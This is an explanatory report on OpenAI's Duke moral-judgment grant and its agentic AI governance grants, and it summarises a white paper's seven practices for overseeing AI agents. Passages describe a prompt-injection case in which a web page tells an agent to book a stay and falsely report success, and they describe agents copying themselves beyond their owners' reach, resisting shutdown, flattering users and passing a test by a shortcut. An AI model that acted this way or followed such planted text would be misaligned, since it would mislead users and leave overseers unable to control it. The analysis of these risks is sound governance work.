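# OpenAI's grants for research on governing AI agents and predicting moral judgments

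## The two grants and the organisations behind them

In July 2022 OpenAI, the San Francisco organisation that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began funding a project at Duke University in North Carolina on predicting human moral judgments. The award came to about $1 million over three years. In December 2023 OpenAI invited applications for grants of $10,000 to $100,000 each for research on AI agents, which are AI systems that can pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision. Both the Duke award and the agent grants offered outside researchers money to study how AI systems should behave.

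### Agents and moral judgments

Asked how to get to a wedding in Leeds, an ordinary chatbot writes out a list of trains. An AI agent can look up the timetable, compare fares, buy a ticket with the user's card and rebook if the train company cancels the service, all without checking back at each step. Its mistakes can therefore be more serious than a wrong train in a list. If it buys the wrong ticket, the user loses money and may find out only on the platform.

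*Research into Agentic AI Systems* (2023), the page on which OpenAI announced the grants, uses the word "agenticness" for how far a system can reach difficult goals in complicated settings, adapting as it goes, while people supervise it only lightly. A program that plans a whole trip, handles unfamiliar booking sites and recovers from a cancellation is much more agentic than one that only buys one kind of ticket on one website.

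A moral judgment is a person's verdict on a case, such as that an act was wrong or that one patient should get a kidney before another. Predicting moral judgments means estimating what verdict people would give on a case they have not yet judged. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it. One is 30 and has waited a year, and the other is 55 and has waited six years. Researchers could show volunteers many such pairs with different ages and waiting times, fit a model to their answers, and use it to estimate which of two new patients the volunteers would choose. A Duke team ran a pilot study along these lines in 2020 and 2021, on the exchanges that match kidney donors with patients, according to Duke Bass Connections' *How to Build Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers can learn what people think from a correct prediction, but not whether those people are right.

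Anyone who claims that a model predicts moral judgments has to specify how accuracy is measured. Matthew Grizzard of Ohio State University, who is not part of the Duke team, led a study comparing the predictions of two older OpenAI models with the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 situations. The predictions correlated highly with the human ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations, according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). Both results are possible because correlation doesn't measure the size of the errors. If people rate three acts 1, 3 and 5 on a ten-point scale and a model predicts 3, 5 and 7, the correlation is perfect, but every prediction is two points too high.

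### A nonprofit and its companies

The name "OpenAI" covers several legal bodies. During the period of both grants, OpenAI Inc., a tax-exempt nonprofit founded in 2015, sat above the companies that build and sell the AI models. One of these, OpenAI LP, was a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn only up to a ceiling. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022, the nonprofit described itself as governing OpenAI LP through its board. A year later, its list of related companies no longer included OpenAI LP but did include OpenAI Holdings LLC and OpenAI Global LLC. OpenAI OpCo, the name on many of OpenAI's contracts, belongs to the same group. The nonprofit changed its name to the OpenAI Foundation on 28 October 2025, as it noted in its return for 2024.

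These distinctions matter because US law treats giving by the two kinds of organisation very differently. A tax-exempt nonprofit files a yearly return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. Completed returns are generally open to public inspection, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990* (2025). The filings of OpenAI's nonprofit for 2016 to 2024 are on the *Openai Inc* page of a nonprofit database kept by ProPublica, an investigative newsroom.

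Schedule I of Form 990 covers grants within the United States. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule I (Form 990)* (2024) require an entry for every US organisation that received more than $5,000 from the filer during the year, with its name and address, the amount and the purpose. OpenAI's entry for Duke in its 2023 return lists a post office box in Durham, a grant of $333,333 and the purpose "Research AI Morality". The form has no column for the researchers, the length of the project or its results.

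For grants to individuals in the United States, a filer reports the type of grant and the number of recipients, but not their names. Grants abroad go on a separate schedule, where the public copy of OpenAI's 2023 return lists regions instead of names. For example, it shows $110,000 for "AI Research" going to an unnamed recipient in Europe. The winners of an open call may well include independent researchers and people outside the United States, so the return may not name them all.

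OpenAI's companies publish no equivalent list. In its 2023 return, the nonprofit reported giving $2,641,712 in grants. It also reported that the for-profit companies had given more than five times as much, over $15 million, in grants and API credits (prepaid use of OpenAI's models through their programming interface), but it did not itemise their contributions.

The IRS also asks filers to report grants they make indirectly, for instance through a joint venture taxed as a partnership. This could cover grants by some of OpenAI's companies, because the nonprofit classed three of them as partnerships in 2023. But the 13 organisations in that year's Schedule I received $2,209,666 between them, which equals the nonprofit's own total for grants to US organisations, so the list does not include the companies' $15 million.

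Duke University's public register of research grants lists OpenAI LP, the company, as the funder of *Making Moral AI*, but the nonprofit reported payments to Duke in its own tax returns. The two records would be consistent if the company signed the agreement and the nonprofit paid. Reporters found the award in a tax return in 2024, and it would not have appeared there if the company had also paid for it. OpenAI announced the grants on AI agents under the name "OpenAI", without specifying which body would pay, so a grant's absence from the nonprofit's Schedule I is weak evidence that OpenAI did not make it.

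### The two grants side by side

OpenAI ran the programme on AI agents as an open call and judged proposals from eligible applicants against criteria it had published. The Duke award was a direct award, arranged with a single recipient. The trade publication eWeek reported that Duke's Moral Attitudes and Decisions Lab carries out the project, with the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong as principal investigator and Jana Schaich Borg as co-investigator.

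| | The agentic AI call | The Duke award |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Research into Agentic AI Systems" | "Making Moral AI"; "Research AI Morality" in the 2023 tax return |
| Size | $10,000 to $100,000 per project | About $1 million over three years |
| Dates | Applications from 14 December 2023 to 20 January 2024, for projects of three to eight months | From 1 July 2022; Duke's register gives 30 June 2026 as the end, press reports gave 2025 |
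| How OpenAI chose recipients | Open call | Direct award to one university |
| How the public learned of it | OpenAI announced it as applications opened, alongside a white paper on governing agents | Mostly through press reports in November 2024 about a tax return |

News coverage has given many readers the wrong date for the Duke award. AI News' *OpenAI funds $1 million study on AI and morality at Duke University* (December 2024) described OpenAI as "awarding" the money, as if the grant were new. By then the project was almost two and a half years old, and the nonprofit had already listed a first payment to Duke in its 2022 return.

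The confusion arose because the returns come out slowly. OpenAI signed its return for 2023 on 13 November 2024. The technology news site TechCrunch then reported the Duke entry in *OpenAI is funding research into ‘AI morality’*, and other outlets assumed the grant had just begun. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noted that the return for 2024 came out in November 2025. On that timetable, a payment made in January can go undisclosed for 22 months. The German news site heise online made a smaller error in *Predicting moral decisions*, saying that OpenAI was paying for a professorship. Duke's register lists the award as a research grant.

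The two grants were not parts of one programme, although they shared a funder and a broad concern. The Duke award began 17 months before OpenAI opened the agentic AI call. Duke's three-year project would have exceeded the call's eight-month limit, and none of the questions OpenAI put to applicants concerned predicting moral judgments.

The Duke award is also about ten times the largest grant that the call allowed. The difference shrinks when the money is spread over time. One million dollars over three years is roughly $28,000 a month, while the call's maximum of $100,000 is $12,500 a month for an eight-month project and $33,000 a month for a three-month one. Only the Duke team had the time to collect data, build a model and test it on new people within one grant.

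### What counts as an output

An output of a grant is something that researchers produced with its money or credits. Most are papers, but a dataset, a piece of software, a book or a talk would also qualify. The best evidence is a funding statement, in which researchers disclose who paid for the work. Schaich Borg began her slides for *A vision for the co-evolution of human and artificial moral intelligence* with one that named OpenAI, the Templeton World Charity Foundation and two funding schemes at Duke. Since she is co-investigator on OpenAI's award to Duke, the talk can be counted among that award's outputs. OpenAI can't be given sole credit, though, because she listed four funders without specifying which work each one funded.

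Attributing a paper to the agentic AI call requires stronger evidence, because OpenAI supports outside research in several ways. According to its grants site, the support may be money or API credits, depending on the programme. In the nonprofit's 2024 return, 14 of the 22 grant entries are labelled "Superalignment Research Grant", which belongs to a separate programme on controlling AI systems more capable than people. If the authors thank OpenAI in a paper on AI agents, the support might have come from that programme, a gift of credits or the call. Crediting the call requires a statement that names it, or confirmation from OpenAI or the recipient that the paper came out of that grant.

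A paper can't be attributed to the OpenAI grant just because it shares the grant's researchers and topic. The Duke researchers were studying moral judgment and AI well before OpenAI funded them, as the kidney pilot of 2020 and 2021 shows. They had also had other funders. The Future of Life Institute had earlier recommended $200,000 for *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence*, a project by a Duke team under the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, a collaborator of both Sinnott-Armstrong and Schaich Borg. A 2023 paper by the same people that doesn't mention OpenAI could have come from that earlier work. It is good evidence of what the team was studying and how, but it doesn't reliably show what OpenAI's million dollars funded.

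Research by people with no known tie to either grant, such as Grizzard's test of ChatGPT, can still show whether the questions OpenAI paid others to study have been answered.

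## The seven practices OpenAI proposed for governing AI agents

The questions in OpenAI's call for research on AI agents came from a white paper that the company published with the call in December 2023. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, proposed seven practices for keeping agents safe and listed 36 open questions about how to carry them out.

They illustrate the problem with an example in which a user outside Japan tells an agent to buy supplies for baking a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. By the time the user notices, it is too late for a refund. The company that trained the model could have made it more reliable, and the company that built the assistant could have made it ask before paying. The user could have withheld their credit card, and the airline could have required a human to confirm the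 purchase.

Each of them can therefore blame the others. In *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, a talk to OpenAI's online community, Shavit (2024) warned that when everybody could have acted, nobody may feel responsible. He and his colleagues want society to agree in advance on what each party should do, so that after an accident a court or an insurer could check who had fallen short. They also want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, so that companies can't blame the software. Shavit recalled that Air Canada tried to do so after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount, but the judge rejected the argument.

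### What makes a system agentic

The white paper divides agenticness, its word for how far a system can handle complex goals without close supervision, into four components:

- **Goal complexity** is how hard the goal would be for a person, and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. A system that answers questions about law and programming has more of it than one that only sorts the questions into those two subjects.
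- **Environmental complexity** covers the number of fields, people and tools involved, and the length of time over which the system has to operate. A program that plays every board game well has more of it than one that plays only chess.
- **Adaptability** is how well the system copes with the unexpected. Human customer-service staff have more of it than an automated system that follows fixed rules.
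- **Independent execution** is how far the system can reliably achieve its goals without human help. A car that drives itself on some roads has more of it than one that needs a driver throughout.

A system can score high on one component and low on another. A thermostat has a high degree of independent execution because it can run for years without anyone touching it, but its goal of holding a set temperature is very simple. A chatbot that answers legal questions does a task that would be hard for most people, but it does nothing until someone types a question, and a person has to act on the answer.

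Because all four components are matters of degree, Shavit and colleagues draw no line between agents and other AI systems. They don't give a scale for any of them or a rule for combining them, so one system is clearly more agentic than another only if it has at least as much of all four and more of at least one. Lawmakers who wanted to regulate "agents" would have to set the threshold themselves.

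Agenticness is a separate matter from consciousness or self-motivation. The agents in the white paper pursue goals that people have set for them.

### Developers, deployers and users

Three parties share the work of keeping an agent safe. The model developer trains the AI model, which sets its general abilities and behaviour. The system deployer builds and runs the product around the model. This includes writing the model's standing instructions, connecting it to tools such as a payment system, and designing the screen that customers see. The user starts the agent and gives it a goal.

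Suppose an AI company trains a model, and a travel firm uses it to build an app with an agent that books and pays for travel. A passenger asks the app to get her to a wedding in Leeds by noon on Saturday for under £150.

The roles can overlap. If the travel firm trains the model further on its own booking records, it also becomes a model developer. Shavit and colleagues don't say how two companies that share a role should divide its duties.

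The paper also doesn't treat the three roles as a formula for assigning blame, because responsibility may depend on the setting. For example, a doctor who uses a diagnostic agent in a hospital may bear more of the responsibility as its user, but if a company sells the same agent to the public as a personal diagnostic tool, the company may bear more.

### Evaluating suitability for the task

Before anyone relies on an agent, the deployer or the user should test whether it can do the job in the conditions where it will be used. The travel firm could check separately that its agent finds the right trains, adds up fares correctly and pays the right amount. One company that was building an agent to troubleshoot Amazon's cloud service tested its information gathering, calculation and reasoning separately. If there are too many subtasks to test, Shavit and colleagues suggest starting with the riskiest,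 such as payments.

An agent that does well on each step can still get the trip wrong, because small failure rates compound. If a booking takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete all 20 only about 82% of the time. The firm can also test the whole task, but it can't simulate every strike, closed line and redesigned website in advance. Rare events like these have slowed the arrival of self-driving cars, and Shavit and colleagues expect something similar with agents. They know of few better solutions than testing the agent from start to finish in conditions as close as possible to real use.

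They also want developers and deployers to find out how much damage an agent could do if someone misused it, for instance to help with a cyberattack.

It is still unclear how much testing is enough, and when a passenger becomes responsible for using the agent in a way the firm never intended. If she asks the travel app to move money between her bank accounts and it sends the money to a stranger, the firm may reply that it tested the app only on tickets.

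### Constraining actions and requiring approval

Deployers can make an agent ask the user before it takes any action where a mistake would be serious, and can block some actions entirely. The travel app might search timetables without asking, but ask the passenger to approve the train, the price and the refund terms before it charges her card. The firm could also block purchases above her £150 limit. It could make the agent pause after an hour until she tells it to continue, so that it doesn't run unsupervised for longer than anyone intended.

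Approval protects the passenger only if she understands what she is approving. After 15 requests in a row, she may press "yes" without reading. Blocking an action can also fail because the agent may get someone else to do it. An agent that can't pay for a ticket but can send email could persuade a human travel agent to book one. Deployers can reduce this risk by letting the agent reach the outside world only through channels they monitor. They can also run it in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, though Shavit and colleagues doubt that existing sandboxes would contain highly capable agents.

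They have no rule for deciding which actions need approval. The decision should depend partly on how reliably the agent has performed each action, but some actions, such as signing a contract, might always need a human's approval. An audience member at Shavit's talk suggested that users set their own spending limits, as they can for cash withdrawals, and he agreed. At the time, he knew of no OpenAI system that could start a transaction without a review. Nine months after posting the talk, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could order groceries and book flights through a web browser (Kolt 2026, *Governing AI Agents*), so the question of which actions need approval now affected its own customers.

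### Setting default behaviours

Passengers rarely spell out everything they want, so an agent needs sensible assumptions to fill the gaps. The model developer is mainly responsible for providing these through training, though the deployer can add more through standing instructions. Shavit and colleagues suggest, for example, that the agent assume users would rather it didn't spend their money. More generally, they suggest that it prefer the least disruptive action that still achieves the goal. On the Leeds trip, the agent would buy a train ticket but wouldn't add a hotel or a railcard. If it couldn't tell whether the passenger needed a return ticket, it would ask her.

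Asking the user questions also has drawbacks. An agent that checks every detail is barely quicker than a booking site, and its questions may lead the user to reveal private information, such as who they are travelling with. Even an agent that knows its user well may serve them badly. By 2023, researchers had found that some models give answers that match what a user seems to believe instead of true ones.

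Defaults can also conflict. The cheapest train tickets are often non-refundable, so an agent that tries to save money may leave the passenger unable to change her plans. Shavit and colleagues ask how to balance conflicting defaults but don't propose an order of priority. They are also unsure who should be responsible for a missing default when the developer never expected its model to be used in a travel app.

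### Making the agent's activity legible

Deployers should show users what the agent did and, where possible, why, because a passenger can only correct a mistake she can see. The simplest way is a ledger of actions, which might record that the agent searched three sites, chose the 8.15 and paid £64. The deployer can also display the agent's chain of thought, the text in which a language model works through a problem step by step. If the agent has confused the city of Leeds with the village of Leeds in Kent, the passenger may notice the error there before Saturday.

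A ledger slows the agent down less than a request for approval, but the user reads it only after the agent has acted. Shavit and colleagues therefore want actions that users review afterwards to be easier to reverse. Under that rule, the travel app could buy a refundable ticket and record it, but would have to ask before buying a non-refundable one.

Early research showed that models sometimes don't rely on the reasoning they write in their chain of thought, so the passenger may read a sensible explanation that had little to do with the choice. Asking the agent to justify the choice later is no better, because it is likely to make something up. Length is also a problem, since an agent can write thousands of words for a single action.

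One remedy would be to require agents to reason, and to communicate with each other, in ordinary language that people can audit. Shavit and colleagues raise this as a question because future systems may perform better if they reason in compressed forms that people can't read.

### Automatic monitoring

Few users will read a long log, so they or the deployer can have a second AI system check it. This monitor compares the agent's reasoning and actions with what the user asked for. If the user asked for a train to Leeds, it would flag a £900 flight to Osaka. Shavit said automatic monitoring was in many ways the most promising of the seven practices.

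Monitoring is also expensive. If the same model reads everything the agent writes, the computing bill may double, and it rises further if the monitor writes out its reasoning. A smaller model costs less but may miss a more capable agent's errors, although recognising a mistake can be easier than doing the task correctly. Deployers that compete on price will be tempted to monitor less. Monitoring may also require deployers to store sensitive records of users' requests. Some people may censor themselves as a result, and an authoritarian government could use the same tools for control.

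The agent and its monitor can also fail together. In an attack called prompt injection, someone plants text that an AI system treats as instructions. For example, a hotel's web page might contain hidden instructions for any agent that reads it to book a week's stay and report that all is well. If the monitor reads the same text, it may follow the same instructions, and the attack would go unnoticed. When an audience member proposed using a monitor from a different company, Shavit liked the idea because more independent checks catch more errors. This would be a partial defence, because models from different companies can share weaknesses if their developers trained them on similar data.

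Deployers would also need a way to verify that a monitor catches an agent's mistakes, especially if the agent is much more intelligent than the monitor. Shavit and colleagues list this among their open questions, along with how to watch for kinds of harm nobody has thought of yet.

### Attributability

Approval and legibility do little to stop a user who means harm. A fraudster could have the travel agent buy 200 train seats with stolen cards. Shavit and colleagues suggest giving each running agent a unique identifier, similar to a business registration, that traces back to the person or company behind it. The rail company could then refuse any agent that didn't provide its identifier before paying.

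In his talk, Shavit sketched how this might work. The agent would sign a message with a secret digital key. The rail company would then check the signature, much as a web browser checks that a website is genuine. He thought the deployer would probably set this up.

Shavit and colleagues would keep identifying AI agents optional in many settings, since a universal scheme would make it easy to track what people do with AI. In high-stakes dealings, such as those involving money or private data, the other party could insist on identification. Criminals would then have good reason to forge identifiers, just as they try to get past identity checks at banks. Identifiers also don't help people who never deal with the agent itself, such as the victims of an attack program that a hacker used an agent to write.

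The white paper lists just two open questions on this practice. One is how society could make such checks work, perhaps by adapting the organisations that already issue certificates to websites. The other is what methods of tracing an agent might exist.

### Interruptibility

Users should be able to stop an agent at any time. The deployer would let them withdraw one permission, such as access to a credit card, or shut the agent down.

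Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause problems. If the passenger halts the agent after it has bought her ticket to Leeds but before it has bought the one home, she may be stranded there. Shavit and colleagues propose that agents prepare a fallback, such as a simple program that would cancel the outward ticket or at least notify her of what was missing. If the agent has started other agents, for instance one to look for a hotel, stopping it must also stop them. The agent should be unable to resist being stopped, and its makers could rank graceful shutdown above all its other goals.

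An audience member asked Shavit whether every action should come with a way to reverse it. He replied that a second agent could read the log and clean up, but that some actions can't be undone. Companies would have to keep agents away from those, he said, or accept that they couldn't safely switch the agents off. He admitted that this was a rough answer from someone who didn't have to build the system.

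Sometimes the user can't or won't stop an agent that is doing harm. The deployer or the owner of the computers running the agent could step in, but either would need to know roughly what its customers' agents were doing. In the worst case, nobody could stop the agent. It might have copied itself to computers beyond its owners' reach, or people might depend on it so heavily, as they do on the electricity grid, that turning it off would do too much harm.

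Interruptibility has eight open questions, more than any other practice. One is whether an agent should ever be able to prevent its own shutdown. Shavit and colleagues would like the answer to be no, but they can imagine a malfunctioning agent that is still helping someone through a life-threatening emergency.

### Indirect effects of widespread use

Even if every agent met all seven standards, their combined use could still cause harm. Shavit and colleagues group these wider effects under four headings and treat over-reliance as a result of the first, adoption races.

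An adoption race begins when competitors fear falling behind. If one software firm lets agents write code without human review, its rivals may feel they have to follow, even though the code occasionally contains serious security flaws. All of them end up open to attack, although each would have preferred to adopt agents more slowly. When an agent performs well on average, firms under pressure can easily overlook its rare but serious failures, and people then come to rely on agents without understanding their limits.

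Agents may displace more workers than earlier software did, because they can adapt to unexpected conditions and gather the context they need. Some people would lose their jobs, and others would have less scarce skills and less secure jobs. Agents could also raise productivity, help workers retrain and give small firms expertise that was previously hard to get. Shavit and colleagues don't predict which effects will be larger. They expect the gains to be uneven, partly because some people lack the technology or the skills to use it, and they call for active policy to share the gains.

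Agents could shift the balance between cyberattack and defence in either direction. Human staff can keep up with attacks partly because there are a limited number of human attackers. Computer systems would become less secure if agents multiplied the attacks but couldn't take over the monitoring, though defenders would gain if agents made monitoring cheaper than attacking.

Correlated failures happen when many agents break down at once because they share a model, similar training data or a power supply. Shavit and colleagues imagine a lender whose loan-approval chatbot fails 1% of the time, with a few employees to handle those cases. With 1,000 applications a day, the staff would normally handle 10, but they would face all 1,000 if one fault disabled every copy of the chatbot. An employee who asked for a larger team would have trouble justifying the cost, since the danger isn't visible in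 daily operation. Eventually, few people may still know how to assess a loan by hand.

### What the white paper leaves unsettled

Shavit and colleagues do not say who should be legally liable when an agent does harm, and they make no strong recommendation on how to structure accountability. They write of "baseline best practices" and avoid the legal term "standard of care", which means the precautions a party must take to escape liability. Their practices might inform such a standard one day. They also mention, without endorsing it, other scholars' proposal to make agents legal persons with compulsory insurance.

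This leaves a gap in their scheme. They want someone to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, but they would assign responsibility by finding out who departed from the agreed practices. If the developer, the travel firm and the passenger all follow the practices and the agent still buys the wrong ticket, nobody is responsible for the lost money. The scheme would need a further rule, such as making the deployer pay regardless of fault.

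The practices also don't include protecting an agent against hijacking, although Shavit and colleagues expect that to be a significant challenge. They avoid recommending ways to train a model to follow its user's goals because the methods were changing too fast. They describe the seven practices as layers of defence that, even together, are not enough to remove the risks of existing AI, let alone catastrophic risks from more advanced systems.

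### Criticism of the framework

Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, warns against deciding liability for AI agents by directly applying the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Under that law, an employer with less control over an agent is less likely to be liable, so a travel firm could protect itself by supervising its software less. Kolt would instead consider which party could have prevented the harm and which has the resources to put it right. For the wrong ticket to Leeds, that would usually mean the travel firm or the model developer, since both know more about the agent than the passenger does.

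He also sees a risk in holding an agent built for one field, such as medicine, to a higher standard of care than a general-purpose agent working in the same field, though this sounds reasonable. The higher standard could deter large developers from building specialised agents at all, and smaller companies with less money to spend on safety might build them instead. The same could happen if courts enforced the white paper's practices more strictly against specialised products.

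Kolt also objects to judging an agent by how well it serves one user. The white paper measures "user-alignment" by whether a system follows its user's goals, but an agent can do that at other people's expense. The travel agent might reserve seats on five trains until the passenger decides, leaving other travellers without seats. Shavit and colleagues partly address this objection by suggesting that agents should refuse to carry out harm that a user intends. But the passenger intends no harm, so this rule wouldn't protect the other travellers.

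Both Kolt and the white paper express doubt that human oversight is enough on its own. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, explains why in more detail and criticises companies that treat the user as the main safeguard. When OpenAI introduced an agent mode in ChatGPT in 2025, for instance, it told users that they were "always in control" because the agent would ask permission before taking consequential actions. Passi and Singh argue that a pause button is little use to people who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it, and that these users take the blame for failures they had no real chance of preventing.

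In one of their examples, researchers asked a system of five cooperating agents about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and checking the answer from the log would have meant reading 7,230 words. An agent can also reach a correct answer by a bad method. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent was supposed to average the speeds of a group of flies. It used the speed of just one fly and, by luck, came close enough to the true average to pass the test. The researchers discovered the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had worked.

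Passi and Singh cite the white paper partly in support of their case, and Shavit and colleagues had already asked in it how to give users enough context and how to prevent rubber-stamping. The two groups disagree about what to do in the meantime. Shavit and colleagues suggest relying more on human approval while methods of testing agents are immature. If Passi and Singh are right, approval is a weak substitute for testing until companies give users the knowledge and visibility to use it well. Passi and Singh want the companies that build and deploy agents to share the work of oversight, with clearer records, staff who have time to read them, and independent reviews after failures.

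Approvals are also limited because they cover single operations, while harm builds up in the overall outcome. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* argues that no major governance framework connects the two. A passenger might approve a train, a taxi and a hotel, each at a fair price, and find that together they cost twice her budget. An automatic monitor of the kind described in the white paper could compare the whole trip with her original request, but the paper leaves open how anyone would verify that such a monitor works.

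Shavit answered some objections in 2024. When asked how agents with different owners should cooperate, he conceded that the white paper hadn't covered the subject in much depth. A researcher from Stanford told him that risk frameworks are easy to write and hard to enforce. He replied that these practices have an advantage over other kinds of AI regulation because users generally have a worse experience when companies ignore the practices. He suggested that customers could warn each other through something like a review site for agents, and careless companies would lose business.

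That would encourage companies to adopt the practices whose benefits customers notice, such as asking before paying. Customers are less likely to notice monitoring, which costs money, and the white paper predicts that deployers will be tempted to cut it so they can charge less than their competitors. Reviews also do little to help people who aren't customers, because a stranger defrauded by an agent may never find out which product was responsible.

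## The agentic AI call, its recipients and its payments

OpenAI accepted applications for its grants on AI agents for 37 days, from noon Pacific time on 14 December 2023 to 9 p.m. on 20 January 2024. It planned to notify the winners on 9 February, subject to compliance checks, and wanted projects that would last three to eight months.

That spring, a member of OpenAI's policy staff said the company had allocated the grants, but no list of winners has been found, nor any paper that lists the call as a funding source. The payments don't appear in the nonprofit's tax return for 2024 either.

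### The terms of the call

Anyone could apply, though OpenAI particularly welcomed academics, nonprofits and independent researchers. It ruled out funding commercial products.

The size of a grant depended on the scope of the proposal. OpenAI said it might add API credits, ChatGPT Plus subscriptions or other services if they would help the research. Credits are valuable because testing an agent means running it many times. To be 95% confident that an agent that books travel gets fewer than 1% of its bookings wrong, a researcher needs about 300 independent bookings without a mistake, because an agent with a 1% failure rate would have only a 5% chance of completing that many correctly. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If each run cost $2, the first test would cost $600 and the second $6,000, which is more than half of the smallest grant.

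OpenAI said it would judge applications on whether they could produce "actionable research" on the impacts and risks of agents. It would consider their relevance to its areas of interest, the proposed methods, the applicants' background and skills, and their alignment with OpenAI's mission. It didn't say how it would weigh these criteria or assess alignment with its mission. For instance, a proposal to study whether companies should delay selling agents would clearly be relevant, but reviewers could disagree about whether it fitted the mission.

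The reviewers also had less than three weeks between the deadline and the planned notice to winners. OpenAI did not give the number of applicants. Its *Cybersecurity Grant Program application*, the form for a different programme, mentions thousands of applications in earlier rounds. If the agent call drew 1,000 applications and each took half an hour to read, the reading alone would have occupied four or five people full-time until the notice went out.

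OpenAI reduced the white paper's 36 open questions on the seven practices to 12 for the call's areas of interest. It also invited research on indirect effects, such as job losses. Automatic monitoring has three questions, more than any other practice. Interruptibility has eight questions in the white paper but only one in the call, about how an agent can fall back gracefully when someone stops it partway through a task. A small team could build and test a solution to that within a few months. OpenAI left out the harder question of whether an agent should ever be able to prevent its own shutdown, although applicants could propose their own questions.

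This selection suited OpenAI's timetable. The company was particularly interested in solutions that could influence the development of agents almost immediately, and gave the next 12 months as an example. Counted from the opening of the call, that period ended in mid-December 2024. An eight-month project would have left developers about two months to act on its results. Many academic journals take longer than that to review a paper, so researchers would have had to share drafts or report to developers directly for their work to be useful in time.

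### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI did not announce a total budget or the number of awards. Ten grants would have cost $100,000 to $1 million in total, and 30 would have cost $300,000 to $3 million.

OpenAI was more specific about other programmes. Its *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), published seven months before the agent call, promised ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow, and named the nonprofit as the organisation behind them. For its Superalignment programme, on controlling AI systems more capable than people, OpenAI planned to spend $10 million on grants of $100,000 to $2 million each, according to the trade publication CIO Dive.

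OpenAI also didn't require the winners of the agent grants to publish anything, and it didn't promise to name them. Applicants to its cybersecurity programme, by contrast, have to explain how they will share their results with others, and OpenAI gives priority to those with a clear plan. The agent call required research to be actionable, and a confidential memo to OpenAI's engineers could have met that requirement. Winners may later have signed agreements with stricter terms.

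These omissions make the programme hard to trace. Because OpenAI didn't say how many grants it would award, outsiders can't tell whether they have found all the recipients.

### What the grants could buy

That same winter, OpenAI was sponsoring a one-year, $150,000 Superalignment fellowship for graduate students, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is paying researchers to stop superintelligent AI from going rogue*. At that rate of $12,500 a month, $100,000 would fund one person for eight months, the longest project OpenAI allowed.

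The table compares that rate with the rates of a cheaper and a more expensive researcher. The $5,000 and $25,000 figures are assumed round numbers, and all the researchers work full-time.

| Assumed cost per month | What $10,000 buys | What $100,000 buys |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 (a PhD student) | 2 months | 20 months |
| $12,500 (OpenAI's fellowship rate) | About 3.5 weeks | 8 months |
| $25,000 (an experienced engineer) | Less than 2 weeks | 4 months |

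OpenAI set no limit in its agent call on overhead, the part of a grant that universities usually take to cover costs such as buildings and administration. If a university added 50% overhead to a project's direct costs, a $100,000 grant would leave about $67,000 for research, which pays for 5.3 months at the fellowship rate. The AI company Thinking Machines limits overhead to 10% of the cash in its *Interactivity Research Grants*, so a university team that wins $100,000 keeps at least $90,000 for research, enough for 7.2 months at the same rate.

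A $10,000 grant couldn't have supported even the PhD student in the table through the shortest project the call allowed. Grants of that size make more sense for people who already have a salary. A professor could use one to hire a student for two months, or to run an experiment on whether people read an agent's approval requests before they press "yes". Paying 1,000 participants $5 each would use half the grant.

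OpenAI has since designed a programme around researchers in this position. Its *Economic Research Exchange Request for Proposals* offers the lead researchers on each project a single payment of $25,000, and covers a research assistant or contractor by the month. The agent call's largest grants, at $100,000, could fund more. One or two people could build a prototype, such as a monitor that checks an agent's purchases, and test it over several months.

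### The search for recipients

The best evidence that OpenAI made the awards is a talk that Shavit, the white paper's lead author, gave to OpenAI's online community. In the talk, which OpenAI posted on 26 April 2024, he said that his colleague Rosie had led a grants programme through which OpenAI had "allocated a whole bunch of large grants" for research on the white paper's questions. The results had not yet come in.

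He was almost certainly referring to Rosie Campbell, whom Shavit and colleagues list as a contributing author of the white paper. In her profile on the Roots of Progress website, Campbell described herself as the leader of OpenAI's Policy Frontiers team, whose work included the governance of agentic systems.

Shavit's account fits the call's timetable. If the projects began on 9 February, even the shortest would still have been running when OpenAI posted his talk. He said the grants were for the questions in his own paper, so he probably meant the agentic AI call. He also called them "large", which is surprising for grants of at most $100,000, and the Superalignment programme made much bigger ones. He didn't say who had won, how many awards there were or how much each was worth.

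As of June 2026, OpenAI's announcement of the call stated only that the programme had closed and did not name the recipients. OpenAI does name winners in some cases, including 14 projects in its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

Twelve searches, six of research preprints and six of the wider web, found no list of recipients and no researcher who names this grant. No project, method or result can therefore be safely credited to the call.

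The searches were too narrow to show that no such work exists. They left out news archives and the full text of likely papers, and covered university news and law schools only in part. Authors often disclose their funding at the end of a paper, or in the first footnote of an American law review article, where a search can easily miss it. Some winners may have thanked OpenAI without naming the programme. Others may have produced software or private advice, or may never have finished.

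The searches did find researchers who acknowledged OpenAI's Superalignment programme. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) acknowledges a Superalignment grant to one author, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists a Superalignment Fast Grant among Christian Schroeder de Witt's sources of support. The lack of any such statement for the agent grants is therefore mildly surprising. It would be more surprising if the two programmes were the same size, but Superalignment's planned budget of $10 million would have paid for 100 of the largest agent grants.

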